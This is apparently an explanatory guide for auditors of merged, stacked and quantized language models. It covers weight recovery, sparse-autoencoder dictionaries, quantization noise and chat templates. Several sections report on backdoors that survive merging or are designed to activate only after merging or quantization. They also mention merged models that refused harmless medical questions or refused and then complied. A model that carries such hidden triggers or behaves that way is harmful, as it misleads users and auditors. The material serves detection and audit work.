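### Recovering the recipe from the weights

If the card gives the parents but no weights, least squares can usually find the weights. Here is an example with three numbers in place of billions. The task vectors are $\tau_A = (2, 0, 1)$ and $\tau_B = (0, 2, 1)$, and the merge minus the base is $d = (1.4, 0.6, 1.0)$. The auditor looks for the $a$ and $b$ that minimise

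$$\|d - a\,\tau_A - b\,\tau_B\|^2$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

$$5a + b = 3.8 \qquad\qquad a + 5b = 2.2$$

The solution is $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.3$, and it leaves nothing unexplained.

Now suppose that B is missing from the list of candidates. The best fit with A alone is $a = 3.8/5 = 0.76$. This is too high because A absorbs the part of B's change that overlaps with its own. The remainder is

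$$d - 0.76\,\tau_A = (-0.12,\ 0.60,\ 0.24)$$

which has 13% of the squared length of $d$. That may sound small for a parent with a weight of 0.3, but squaring shrinks minor contributions. For two unrelated task vectors of equal length, leaving out the one with weight 0.3 would leave only about 16%.

The remainder is also a clue to the missing parent, since it has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with $\tau_B$. An auditor can compare it with the task vectors of other candidates or decompose it as a weight difference in its own right. If the publisher disclosed the true weights, the missing change follows exactly, by a rearrangement that *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* (2026) sets out in general form:

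$$\tau_B = \frac{d - 0.7\,\tau_A}{0.3} = (0, 2, 1)$$

Dividing by 0.3 also makes any rounding error more than three times as large.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested whether least squares could recover the mixing coefficients of public merges of 7-billion-parameter models from only a sample of the weights. They required the coefficients, including the base's, to sum to one, so that the fit uses the differences between models instead of their raw weights, which are almost identical in related models. For NeuralPipe-7B, the layer-by-layer blend they recovered had a correlation with the published curve of 0.999 for the attention matrices and 0.970 for the MLP matrices. The fit went wrong only in the first layer's MLP, where the two parents differ too little for any method to separate them.

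The third test shows how a missing parent can make the weights misleading. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from a single merge, Monarch-7B. When the list of candidate parents included Monarch-7B, the fit gave it a weight of 1.000. When the list included only older ancestors, one of them got 0.44, which reflected shared ancestry rather than a proportion in any merge recipe.

### Where least squares breaks down

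TIES does not apply a single weight to each parent, because trimming and sign conflicts affect each number differently. Applied to the two task vectors above, without trimming, it gives $(2, 2, 1)$. Only one parent makes each of the first two changes, so TIES keeps them in full, while the third is an average. The best-fitting weight is 0.83 for each parent, which leaves 7% of the squared length unexplained even though no parent is missing.

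DARE's random dropping has a similar effect on a larger scale. The fitted weights are right on average, but when the parents are unrelated, the fit leaves a share of about one minus the density unexplained, which is 40% at a density of 0.6. An auditor could easily mistake this noise for another parent or later fine-tuning.

A different problem is that nearly parallel parents make the merge weights hard to estimate. If $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ point in almost the same direction, weights of 0.7 and 0 produce nearly the same merge as 0.35 and 0.35. At a correlation of 0.987, the standard error of each weight is about six times what it would be for unrelated parents. The exact split matters little for large changes, since both parents share them, but it does matter for a backdoor that only one parent has.

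Monarch-7B combines all three difficulties. It is a DARE-TIES merge with a density of 0.6, and two of its three parents have task vectors correlated at 0.987. Bin Adil and Aamir still recovered weights of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, against published values of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, presumably because the noise averages out over so many samples. However, their tool could not confirm that the model is a merge at all. It tests this by measuring how much of the best single parent's error the full mixture removes. An exact merge scores close to 1, and an ordinary sibling fine-tune scores around 0.25 by chance, so the tool requires 0.30. Monarch scored 0.219 and was labelled "ambiguous".

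TIES and DARE both leave many weights exactly at the base's values. With two parents at a density of 0.3, about half of the weights would be unchanged. This pattern suggests one of these recipes, though adding an ordinary adapter to bfloat16 weights and rounding the result can produce it too.

### Stacked layers

SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers. Its developers put the last 24 layers of one copy of a 32-layer model after the first 24 layers of another copy, then trained the result further. Counting from 0, position 24 in the stack holds a copy of the original layer 8, which now receives the output of layer 23 instead of layer 7.

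No dictionary for the original model properly fits the layers after that seam. The dictionary for layer 8 learned from activations that had passed through nine layers, but at position 24 they have passed through twenty-five. The dictionary for layer 24 has roughly the right depth but comes from a different layer. Subtracting activations is difficult for the same reason, since no layer of the original corresponds to position 24. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool does not decompose merges with a different number of layers, and it reported no match for SOLAR.

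Some comparisons are still possible:

- Up to the first seam, an untrained stack computes exactly what its first parent does, so that parent's dictionaries fit and the activations should be identical. Any difference means that somebody changed the weights after stacking.
- Each copied layer should match a layer of some parent exactly. Comparing every layer with every candidate layer reveals the order of the stack and singles out layers that were trained later.
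- After a seam, the auditor can apply the source layer's dictionary and measure its FVU on the stack and on the parent. The dictionary is usable only where the two are close.
- The auditor can train a crosscoder on the stack and a parent, since a crosscoder doesn't need matching layer numbers.
- The outputs of the stack and its parents remain comparable on any prompt.

A stack can also keep the original number of layers, with the early ones from one fine-tune and the later ones from another. Each layer then has the same number as in its parent. In the early layers, the auditor should find no difference from the first parent. The later layers are the second parent's, so any difference from that parent's activations comes from the altered input. The auditor also needs to check the parts outside the layers. In the two-slice merges of *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging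 Models* (2026), MergeKit took the input embeddings from the first slice's model and the final normalisation and output head from the second's.

### Dictionaries applied to merged models

Nobody seems to have published a test of a released dictionary or a crosscoder on a merged large language model. The closest study is *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (Horn and Elliott, 2024). Horn and Elliott trained a one-layer model on English and Python, fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on children's stories, and merged the two with SLERP. On each parent's own subject, the merged model was about 20% less accurate than that parent and about 20% more accurate than the base model.

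Horn and Elliott trained a new sparse autoencoder on each model and counted two latents as the same if their activations correlated above 0.8. By this rule, 1,210 of the merge's latents came from one of its parents. Of these, 481 were already in the base model and 729 had appeared during fine-tuning. One latent for assigning values to variables appeared in all four models.

The SAEs had 16,384 latents each, so only about 7% of the merge's latents had a match. Merging did not necessarily destroy the rest, because two SAEs trained separately can divide the same activations in different ways. The study has no pair of SAEs trained on the same model to show how many matches to expect. Applying a single SAE to all four models would have avoided this problem.

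Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, studied larger models using probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a known property from a model's activations. They merged the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with its mathematics and coding versions. The best merges mostly scored between their parents on benchmarks, but probes could often extract more information about grammar and word structure from a merge's last layer than from either parent's. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a merge's internal features lie between its parents' just because its behaviour does.

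*Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also uses SAEs, but trains them on task vectors to merge models with less interference. The resulting dictionaries describe weights, so an auditor can't use them to interpret activations.

If a merge is a plain average of fine-tunes from one base, a dictionary trained on the base will probably fit the merge about as well as it fits the parents. This is easy to check by measuring the dictionary's FVU on the merge and each parent with the same text.

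### Does unsafe behaviour survive merging?

Ordinary abilities often survive merging well. In *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging* (2026), a study of models that detect duplicated code, the best method kept 96 to 99% of each specialist's performance when the parents shared a base. Merges across different bases were weaker and less stable. Results also depend on the merging method. Goddard and colleagues merged a medical fine-tune of Llama 2-7B, which scored 24.1 on a medical exam, with the official chat model, which scored 35.5. The merged model scored 36.7 with averaging and 27.6 with DARE-TIES.

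Safety training that all the parents share should survive as well, since averaging preserves common changes. The result is less predictable when the parents were trained differently. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models that formally refused a harmful request and then discussed the underlying intent at length, and others that refused harmless medical questions.

The clearest measurements are of backdoors in image classifiers. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) merged six models, two of which had a backdoor, and measured how often the trigger worked on those two models' tasks.

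| Models with a backdoor | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits and cars | 99.1% | 59.1% | 89.5% |
| House numbers and textures | 94.3% | 82.8% | 94.0% |

Combining a backdoored model with five others weakened the trigger but never came close to removing it. TIES preserved the trigger better in both cases, perhaps because TIES doesn't dilute a large change present in only one parent. Sigrist and Waldis found that TIES did worse than simpler recipes on ordinary benchmarks, so a merge that has lost some of its parents' abilities may still have their backdoors.

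An attacker who expects the model to be merged can design a trigger to work after merging. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) tested such a trigger, again on image models. After a TIES merge, it worked 99.7% of the time on one task and 78.9% on average on five others. A defence applied to the merged model cut these figures to 1.1% and 15.0%.

Comparable figures for language models are hard to find. Until they are available, a small weight in the merge recipe is a poor reason to skip a parent model. If a parent has a known backdoor, the auditor should try the trigger directly on the merge. This takes a few prompts and doesn't require a dictionary.

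## What does quantization do to features and to weight differences?

Auditors often have to work with quantized models because they are all that some publishers release and many users run. Quantization and full fine-tuning both change nearly every weight slightly, so an auditor comparing weights can easily mistake one for the other. In the Nemotron example, even rounding to 16 bits erased much of a weak adapter, and 8-bit and 4-bit formats are far coarser.

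### Round-to-nearest quantization

The simplest scheme stores each weight as a small integer, along with one scale for a whole group of weights. With $b$ bits per weight,

$$s = \frac{\max_i |W_i|}{2^{b-1}-1} \qquad\qquad \hat{W}_i = s \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{W_i}{s}\right)$$

The scale $s$ is the gap between neighbouring values, so rounding changes no weight by more than $s/2$. If the largest weight in a group is 0.2, the gap is 0.0016 at 8 bits and 0.0286 at 4 bits. A weight of 0.05 becomes 0.0504 at 8 bits and 0.0571 at 4 bits. Since the largest weight sets the gap for its whole group, smaller groups usually mean smaller errors.

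The common formats refine this scheme. The table draws partly on summaries in *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) and *DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

| Format | How it works |
|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | Uses 8-bit integers but gives a few outlier dimensions higher precision |
| NF4 | Uses 16 unevenly spaced values suited to normally distributed weights, with one scale per small block |
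| GPTQ | Chooses the rounding to limit the change in each layer's output, using sample text |
| AWQ | Uses sample text to find the most important channels and rescales them before rounding |
| SmoothQuant | Shifts some of the scale of the activations into the weights, so that both are easier to round |
| GGUF types | A family of block-wise formats with labels such as Q8_0 and Q4_K_M; one file can mix several |
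| FP8 | Uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, so the gap is larger for larger weights |

An auditor can repeat NF4 or plain FP8 rounding from the weights alone. GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant also depend on the sample text used for calibration, which the publisher may not name.

### How many features survive rounding

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) is the most direct test of a dictionary on quantized models. Duan applied round-to-nearest quantization to the attention and MLP weights of Gemma-2-2B, with one scale per output channel. Duan then used a frozen Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents to encode the layer 12 activations of the original and quantized models on the same 500,000 tokens.

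For each latent, Duan computed the correlation between its activation strengths in the two models. A latent "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" from 0.5 to 0.9, and was "damaged" below 0.5. The percentages cover the 7,144 latents that were active on more than one token in a thousand. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a negative change is an improvement.

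| Bits | Survived | Degraded | Damaged | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, the model's predictions improved, but nearly a fifth of the latents degraded. A publisher who checks only perplexity could therefore call a quantized file lossless even though many of its latents behave differently.

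Strong latents survived quantization much more often than weak ones. At 6 bits, 92% of the quarter with the highest peak activation survived, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest. This helps auditors, who mostly look for latents that respond strongly to something. But the test excluded latents active on fewer than one token in a thousand, and these probably include most of the latents that respond to a rare backdoor trigger.

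Survival also depends on depth. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, 99.95% of active latents survived 6-bit rounding at layer 2 but only 62.4% did at layer 4, probably because errors from each rounded layer accumulate in the residual stream. Raising the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the layer 4 survival rate from 80% to 44%.

The Gemma figures need a larger caveat, because even the full-precision model predicted text unusually badly. Its perplexity was 459 when Duan split the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and 46 with a longer context. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the same model has a perplexity of about 21 on similar text, even with an SAE spliced in. Neuronpedia's page for an SAE of the same kind, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, implies a perplexity of about 19 on other text.

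One possible cause is a missing start-of-text token, which Gemma models rely on heavily, but Duan did not test this. If it is the cause, the dictionary was receiving unusual activations, and the survival rates may not apply to normal use. The improvement at 7 bits recurred in five samples of text and with the longer context, but all of those runs may share the same fault. The overall decline is better supported, because Pythia-70M had a more ordinary baseline and its survival rate fell similarly, from 98.3% at 8 bits to 14.5% at 4 bits.

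### A test in which the dictionary's fit hardly changed

A 2026 forum post, *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, seems to suggest the opposite. It applied the official dictionaries for Gemma 3 4B and 12B to 8-bit (LLM.int8()) and 4-bit (NF4) copies of those models and measured the FVU.

| Model | Layer | FVU at 16 bits | FVU at 8 bits | FVU at 4 bits | Increase in loss at 4 bits |
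|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 0.0035 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 | 0.0042 | 0.0041 | 0.0044 | 2.7% |

The post also checked how far rounding moved the activations. The shift was 1.10 to 1.87 times as large as the dictionary's own error, so the dictionary must have captured much of it.

The two results can both be right because FVU measures how well the dictionary rebuilds whatever activation it receives, while Duan's correlation measures whether each latent is still active on the same tokens and with similar strength. If rounding shifts an activation slightly, the dictionary may rebuild the shifted version just as well with a different mix of latents. The post notes this limit of FVU and suggests comparing the features themselves as a next step.

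The rounding schemes also differ. NF4 uses a separate scale for each small block of weights, whereas Duan used one for each output channel, which contains thousands. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) used small groups on a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and reports a relative weight error of 0.107 at 4 bits. Duan reports 0.214 at 4 bits and 0.100 at 5. The two papers may define relative error differently, but the figures suggest that a typical 4-bit file is closer to Duan's 5-bit result than to the 4-bit one.

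A third possible explanation is that a few very large activations dominate the FVU, as suggested earlier for MedGemma. This is plausible but untested under quantization. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that, in the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, the FVU outside the single largest direction is typically about 2.1 times the reported figure. Doubling 0.0035 still gives a very low FVU, so that direction alone cannot fully explain the result. Extreme activations at the start of each text could contribute more, if the forum test included them.

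The best evidence that a low FVU is uninformative for Gemma 3 comes from pruning, which compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned half the weights of Gemma 3 1B with a method called Wanda. Perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, so the model could barely predict text, but the official dictionary's FVU rose only from 0.011 to 0.024. This may only show that FVU can stay low when a model is broken, although Borobia and colleagues conclude that the dictionary remains usable at this level of pruning.

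Their figures also show why auditors shouldn't compare FVU across model families. FVU was 0.011 for the unpruned Gemma 3 1B and 0.267 for the unpruned Gemma 2 2B.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) compared dictionaries more thoroughly in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, but again only on pruned models. They removed half of the targeted weights in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B and found that dictionaries trained on the original models worked almost as well as new ones trained on the pruned models. Pruning results are some guide to quantization, because both tend to affect the same latents. Duan chose a level of pruning that raised Gemma's perplexity about as much as 6-bit rounding did. Of the latents that failed to survive at least one method, 79% failed to survive both.

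The most useful missing experiment is to run Duan's correlation test on the formats people publish, such as NF4 and the GGUF types. Before interpreting a quantized fine-tune, an auditor can run a version of this test by encoding the base model and a quantized copy of it with the same dictionary, then discarding latents that correlate poorly between the two.

### Probes and steering directions survive better than single latents

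A probe reads one direction for a labelled concept, such as whether a prompt is harmful. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four such concepts on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then froze the probes and measured their AUC (also called AUROC) on updated versions of each model.

| Update | Median change in AUC | Tests in which AUC fell by 0.05 or more |
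|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() or NF4 | −0.002 | 1.5% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | −0.006 | 3.3% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% |
| LoRA fine-tuning on a 4-bit base (QLoRA) | −0.057 | 53.8% |

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that quantization alone affected frozen probes much less than fine-tuning did. So for these concepts, an auditor can reasonably attribute a large shift along a known direction to fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuned model is quantized.

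Probes may hold up better than latents under quantization partly because they are trained to separate two groups of examples, so a small error on each example seldom changes the ranking. A latent, by contrast, is active on a token only if its value exceeds a threshold. AUC is also unaffected by a shift that moves every score by the same amount. In Varshney's constructed example, such a shift left AUC unchanged but cut accuracy at a fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550. The same kind of shift could switch a latent on or off.

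Steering directions have been similarly stable. Bhandari and Wade computed them separately in 16-bit and NF4 versions of four models, and the two versions had cosine similarities of 0.945 to 0.990. But as Varshney points out, such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two estimates would agree in the same model. For a direction computed as the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts, the expected cosine between two independent estimates is about

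$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of prompts per group, split between the two estimates, and $d$ is the number of entries in an activation. The separation $\rho$ is the distance between the group averages divided by the typical spread of a single entry.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Varshney used 89 prompts per group, and this formula gives 0.982. At 8 bits, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.9999 with the original, so the test detected no movement. At 4 bits, that cosine was 0.965, while two estimates within the 4-bit model had an average cosine of 0.980 with each other. The gap between 0.965 and 0.980 was about three times the variation between random splits, so the direction had probably rotated slightly.

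### FP8 rounding and a small fine-tune

Quantization is a bigger problem for weight differences, because the rounding error may be larger than the change under study. A small change can round back to the base weight, as in the bfloat16 merges described earlier. Yu and colleagues point out that ordinary rounding favours this outcome. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 5.0 to 5.3 and the format stores only whole numbers, rounding gives 5.0, which erases the change. Storing 6.0 would preserve the direction of the change but add a larger error.

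They measured this effect on DeepSeek-V3, which they fine-tuned to converse in a distinctive style and then rounded to FP8. They compared the true weight difference with the difference between the rounded fine-tune and the base, and scored style and general ability from 0 to 2.

| Version | Cosine with the true difference | Style | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 16-bit | – | 0.215 | 1.501 |
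| Fine-tune, 16-bit | 1.000 | 1.709 | 1.438 |
| FP8, one scale per block | 0.239 | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| FP8, one scale per channel | 0.261 | 1.323 | 1.501 |
| FP8 with SmoothQuant | undefined | 1.378 | 1.491 |
| FP8 with AWQ | undefined | 1.399 | 1.479 |

The measured difference has a cosine of about 0.25 with the true one, so 93 to 94% of its squared length lies outside the true direction. An auditor who decomposed it to find what the fine-tune changed would mostly be studying rounding error. Standard FP8 rounding also removed a quarter to two fifths of the style gain but preserved general ability, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the loss.

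The cosine is a poor guide to how much of the trained behaviour remains, however. Yu and colleagues also tried choosing the block scales to minimise the average squared rounding error. One version had a cosine of 0.235, almost the same as standard rounding, but its style score was only 0.260. The reason this approach can fail is that

$$\left\|\left(\hat{W} - W_{\text{base}}\right) - \left(W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}\right)\right\|^2 = \left\|\hat{W} - W_{\text{ft}}\right\|^2$$

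The base cancels out, so minimising this error gives no special protection to the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights.

The paper's own method, Delta-Aware Quantization, chooses the scales to preserve the signs or the direction of the weight changes. In one setting it restored the style score to 1.718, slightly above the 16-bit fine-tune, but the cosine was only 0.363. A quantized file can evidently keep a behaviour almost intact even when its weight difference looks mostly like noise.

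This was a pilot on one model with one small dataset. DeepSeek released the base model in FP8, and Yu and colleagues converted it to 16 bits before fine-tuning. Its weights therefore started on the FP8 grid, which may make small changes more likely to round back to the base value. The figures could differ for a base released in 16 bits.

### Why AWQ and SmoothQuant break direct subtraction

The table has no cosine for AWQ or SmoothQuant because both methods rescale the weights. They multiply each input channel of a matrix by a factor and divide the corresponding input by the same factor:

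$$Wx = (WS)(S^{-1}x)$$

$S$ is a diagonal matrix of these factors. The layer's output is the same before rounding, but the file stores a rounded version of $WS$. Leaving out the rounding error, subtracting the base gives

$$W_{\text{ft}}S - W_{\text{base}} = \Delta W\,S + W_{\text{base}}(S - I)$$

The second term has nothing to do with fine-tuning and can easily be much larger than the first. Suppose a base weight is 0.050, fine-tuning raises it to 0.051, and the factor for its channel is 2. The file then stores about 0.102, so the apparent change is about 0.052 instead of 0.001.

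An auditor may be able to undo the rescaling. Most fine-tunes stay close to their base, so the number that best scales a base column to match the stored column should be close to that channel's factor. Dividing each stored column by its factor restores the original scale, though the rounding error remains. Nobody seems to have tested how well this works for auditing.

Comparisons of residual-stream activations avoid the problem, because the factors cancel before a sublayer adds its output to the stream. Some methods, such as QuaRot, also rotate activations. If the rotation applies to the residual stream, the auditor has to reverse it before using a dictionary trained on the original model.

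### How much of a weight difference survives rounding

An idealised example shows why the number of bits matters so much. Suppose the largest weight in each group is 0.2, fine-tuning changes each weight by about 0.001 (the root mean square, $\delta$), and the rounding error is independent of the change. Rounding errors are spread evenly between $-s/2$ and $s/2$, so their standard deviation is $s/\sqrt{12}$. The expected cosine between the true difference and the measured one is then

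$$\cos \approx \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + s^2/12}}$$

| Bits | Gap $s$ | Typical rounding error | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0016 | 0.00045 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.0286 | 0.0082 | 0.12 |

At 8 bits, the measured difference is mostly real. At 4 bits, the typical error is eight times the change.

Real models can have smaller errors. For 4-bit rounding of Gemma-2-2B, Duan measured an average squared error of $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is a typical error of 0.0021. With that error, a change of 0.001 would have an expected cosine of 0.43. But many fine-tunes make smaller changes, and a change of 0.0001 would have an expected cosine of only 0.05.

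### Finding a low-rank change in the noise

The change can survive even when the cosine is low. Rounding error spreads across every direction of a matrix, while a LoRA fine-tune concentrates its change in a few, so the SVD can pick out a change much too small to see in individual weights.

Take a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in the 4-bit example, and suppose the change has rank 16 with equal singular values. Its total size is $0.001 \times 4{,}096 = 4.10$, so each singular value is $\theta = 4.10/\sqrt{16} = 1.02$. For random noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.0082$, the largest singular value is close to

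$$2\sigma\sqrt{4{,}096} = 1.06$$

The change may seem to fall just below this noise edge. But adding noise to a low-rank matrix also pushes up its singular values. Random matrix theory predicts that each will appear near

$$\theta + \frac{4{,}096\,\sigma^2}{\theta} = 1.30$$

The auditor should therefore see 16 singular values near 1.30, above the edge at 1.06. By the same theory, keeping only those 16 components would raise the cosine with the true change from 0.12 to about 0.73.

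This works only if $\theta$ is larger than $\sigma\sqrt{4{,}096} = 0.53$. Halving the change in the example would bring $\theta$ below that threshold, as would spreading a change of the same size evenly over more than about 60 directions. The noise is therefore much more likely to hide the changes in full fine-tunes such as Vicuna, whose difference from Llama 2-7B has fairly high rank.

Real rounding error is also less uniform than the example assumes. Rows with large weights have larger errors, which could produce strong directions unrelated to training. To see what rounding alone produces, an auditor can quantize the base, subtract the original base and compute the singular values of the difference. Only singular values that clearly exceed those of this control are good evidence of fine-tuning.

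### Finding the full-precision original

The best remedy is to find the unquantized file that the publisher started from. Model cards for quantized copies often name it. With that file, the auditor can use all the methods for unquantized models.

With plain round-to-nearest, an auditor can also check that the named file is the right one, because every weight in the true original must lie within half a gap of the stored value, apart from small numerical differences. In the 4-bit example, if a model differs from the true original by normally distributed changes with a typical size of 0.001, about 2.8% of its weights would break this rule, or about 470,000 weights in a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The check therefore easily distinguishes a fine-tune from its base, even though the rounding error is much larger than the difference between them. It does not work for GPTQ, which by design can move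 a weight further than half a gap, or for AWQ unless the auditor first undoes the rescaling.

A quantized file sometimes behaves differently from the original, so auditing the original is not enough. Bhandari and Wade found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 scored 0.545 on grade-school mathematics at 16 bits and 0.365 in NF4, although its steering directions had barely changed. Kadadekar, as cited by Varshney, found that refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points at 4 bits while output quality was maintained. A publisher could also design weights that behave badly only after quantization. The auditor should therefore run at least the most important behavioural tests on the quantized file.

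### Quantizing the base in the same way

If no original is available, the auditor can quantize the base in the same format and compare the two quantized models:

$$h\left(Q(W_{\text{ft}})\right) - h\left(Q(W_{\text{base}})\right)$$

This gives both models the same precision and describes the fine-tune that users actually run. It works best when the change from fine-tuning is small compared with the gap between stored values, because most weights then round to the same value in both models and their errors cancel. In the 4-bit example, about 97% of the weights would be identical.

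Matched rounding also helps with weight differences at 4 bits but can hurt at 8. These estimates again assume normally distributed changes and use the same scales for both models:

| Comparison | Expected cosine at 4 bits | Expected cosine at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized fine-tune minus full-precision base | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Quantized fine-tune minus quantized base | 0.21 | 0.84 |

At 8 bits, the change is more than half the size of the gap, so the two rounding errors no longer cancel and the base's error adds to the fine-tune's. The break-even point comes when the typical change is about one eighth of the gap. At 4 bits, the improvement is larger than the cosine suggests, because the noise edge in the SVD falls from 1.06 to about 0.60 while the singular values of the rank-16 change appear near 1.11.

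The auditor should quantize the base with the scales stored in the fine-tune's file so that the rounding matches closely. Recomputing the scales could shift every stored value in a group if fine-tuning changed that group's largest weight. An exact match may be impossible without the publisher's sample text for GPTQ, AWQ and any GGUF file made with sample text. In those cases, the auditor can quantize the base several times with different sample texts and ignore any difference between the fine-tune and the base that is no larger than the variation among those copies.

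Matched quantization cannot recover changes that rounding erased. This matters little to people who run the quantized file, but it could mislead an auditor who wants to know what the publisher trained the model to do. The comparison can also pick up differences in how rounding affects the two models, since fine-tuning may make some behaviours more fragile than others. If a latent shifts between the quantized base and the quantized fine-tune, the auditor should check how far it shifts between the full-precision base and the quantized base. If the two shifts are similar in size, the first could easily be due to rounding.

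## What changes when the tokenizer or chat template differs?

Even when two models run at the same precision, an auditor can compare their activations only if both receive the same tokens in the same positions. With a different tokenizer or chat template, the inputs no longer match, so differences in activations reflect both the input and the training.

### One exchange in two formats

Suppose a user writes "Hello" and the model answers "Hi". The table shows how Gemma 2's template and ChatML, the format Qwen models use, turn this exchange into tokens. Both mark the start and end of each message with special tokens, which *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists for several model families. The ChatML version has no system message.

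| Position | Gemma 2 | ChatML |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start-of-text marker | turn-start marker |
| 2 | turn-start marker | "user" |
| 3 | "user" | newline |
| 4 | newline | "Hello" |
| 5 | "Hello" | turn-end marker |
| 6 | turn-end marker | newline |
| 7 | newline | turn-start marker |
| 8 | turn-start marker | "assistant" |
| 9 | "model" | newline |
| 10 | newline | "Hi" |
| 11 | "Hi" | turn-end marker |

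The sequences differ from the first token because only Gemma's begins with a start-of-text marker. Every later token is offset by one position, so an auditor who subtracts one sequence's position 5 from the other's compares "Hello" with a turn-end marker.

Deleting the start marker would line the positions up again, but the inputs would still differ because the two formats use different turn markers and different role names for the model. Since an activation depends on all earlier tokens, even the activations for "Hello" and "Hi" would reflect the format. A Gemma tokenizer also splits each ChatML marker into several ordinary tokens unless someone has added the markers to its vocabulary.

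### How much chat behaviour depends on template tokens

Auditors have good reason to include template tokens in a comparison, even though these tokens carry no content of their own. Minder and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Of its 134 chat-only latents, 40% were active mainly on template tokens, and 67% had at least a third of their activations there.

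To test whether these activations affect the output, they built a hybrid that runs the chat model's later layers on the chat model's layer 13 activations at template tokens and the base model's at all other tokens. The table gives the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions, so a lower value means the hybrid's predictions are closer to them.

| Activations passed to the later layers | Full response | First nine tokens |
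|---|---|---|
| Base model's only | 0.282 | 1.047 |
| Base model's, plus the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 latents | 0.230 | about 0.52 |
| Chat model's at template tokens, base model's elsewhere | 0.239 | 0.507 |
| Base model's, plus all latents | about 0.12 | about 0.23 |

Replacing the activations at the template tokens closed 52% of the gap over the first nine tokens, about as much as the 1,588 most chat-specific latents did. Over the full response it closed only 15%. The template tokens therefore seem to matter most for how a reply begins, which is often where a model commits itself to answering or refusing. (The nine tokens exclude the very first one. A template token comes right before it, so the hybrid would match the chat model almost perfectly there.)

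A steering test gives similar evidence. Minder and colleagues added a latent for harmful requests to the tokens of the prompt "How do I make cheese?" but not to the reply. The chat model first refused to give instructions, citing safety among other reasons, and then described the process anyway.

It is less clear why so many chat-only latents are active on these tokens. Chat training may teach a model to store a summary of the request there. But the base model may also have rarely or never seen these tokens, and a latent that only reflects how unfamiliar they are would also look chat-only. The hybrid experiment supports the first explanation, since the later layers clearly use the information at these positions.

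Unfamiliar tokens caused problems in the Llama models, where the embeddings of some template tokens are very different. Minder and colleagues replaced those tokens with ordinary text (newlines and number signs) before training their crosscoders.

Two other results are consistent with the template accounting for part of the chat-only set, although neither isolates its effect. An independent L1 crosscoder for the same Gemma pair, trained without the template, classed 1.6% of its latents as chat-only, compared with 4.3% for the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues. The independent crosscoder was also much smaller, which may explain some of the difference. Minder and colleagues also compared Gemma 2 2B's chat version with a medical fine-tune of it, so both models had already been trained on the template. Their BatchTopK crosscoder found no fine-tune-only latents, but the medical fine-tune was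 probably also a smaller change than the chat tuning.

### Outlier activations and the start token

Some of the tokens a template adds also produce extreme activations. In the 2024 tests of dictionaries on base and chat models, an SAE trained on one model could not reconstruct the other's activations at a few tokens where the activations had very large norms. The researchers recorded where these tokens occurred in ordinary text without a chat template.

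| Model | Share of tokens | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 0.05% | All at the start token |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | 0.17% | 29% at the start token, the rest within the first ten positions |
| Gemma v1 2B, base and chat | 0.19% | All at the start token |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19% | 63% at the start token, 26% at the first newline, 11% at paragraph symbols |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.22% | 53% at the start token, 46% at newlines |

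These shares could be higher in chat-formatted text, because a template adds newlines throughout a conversation, but these tests did not measure that.

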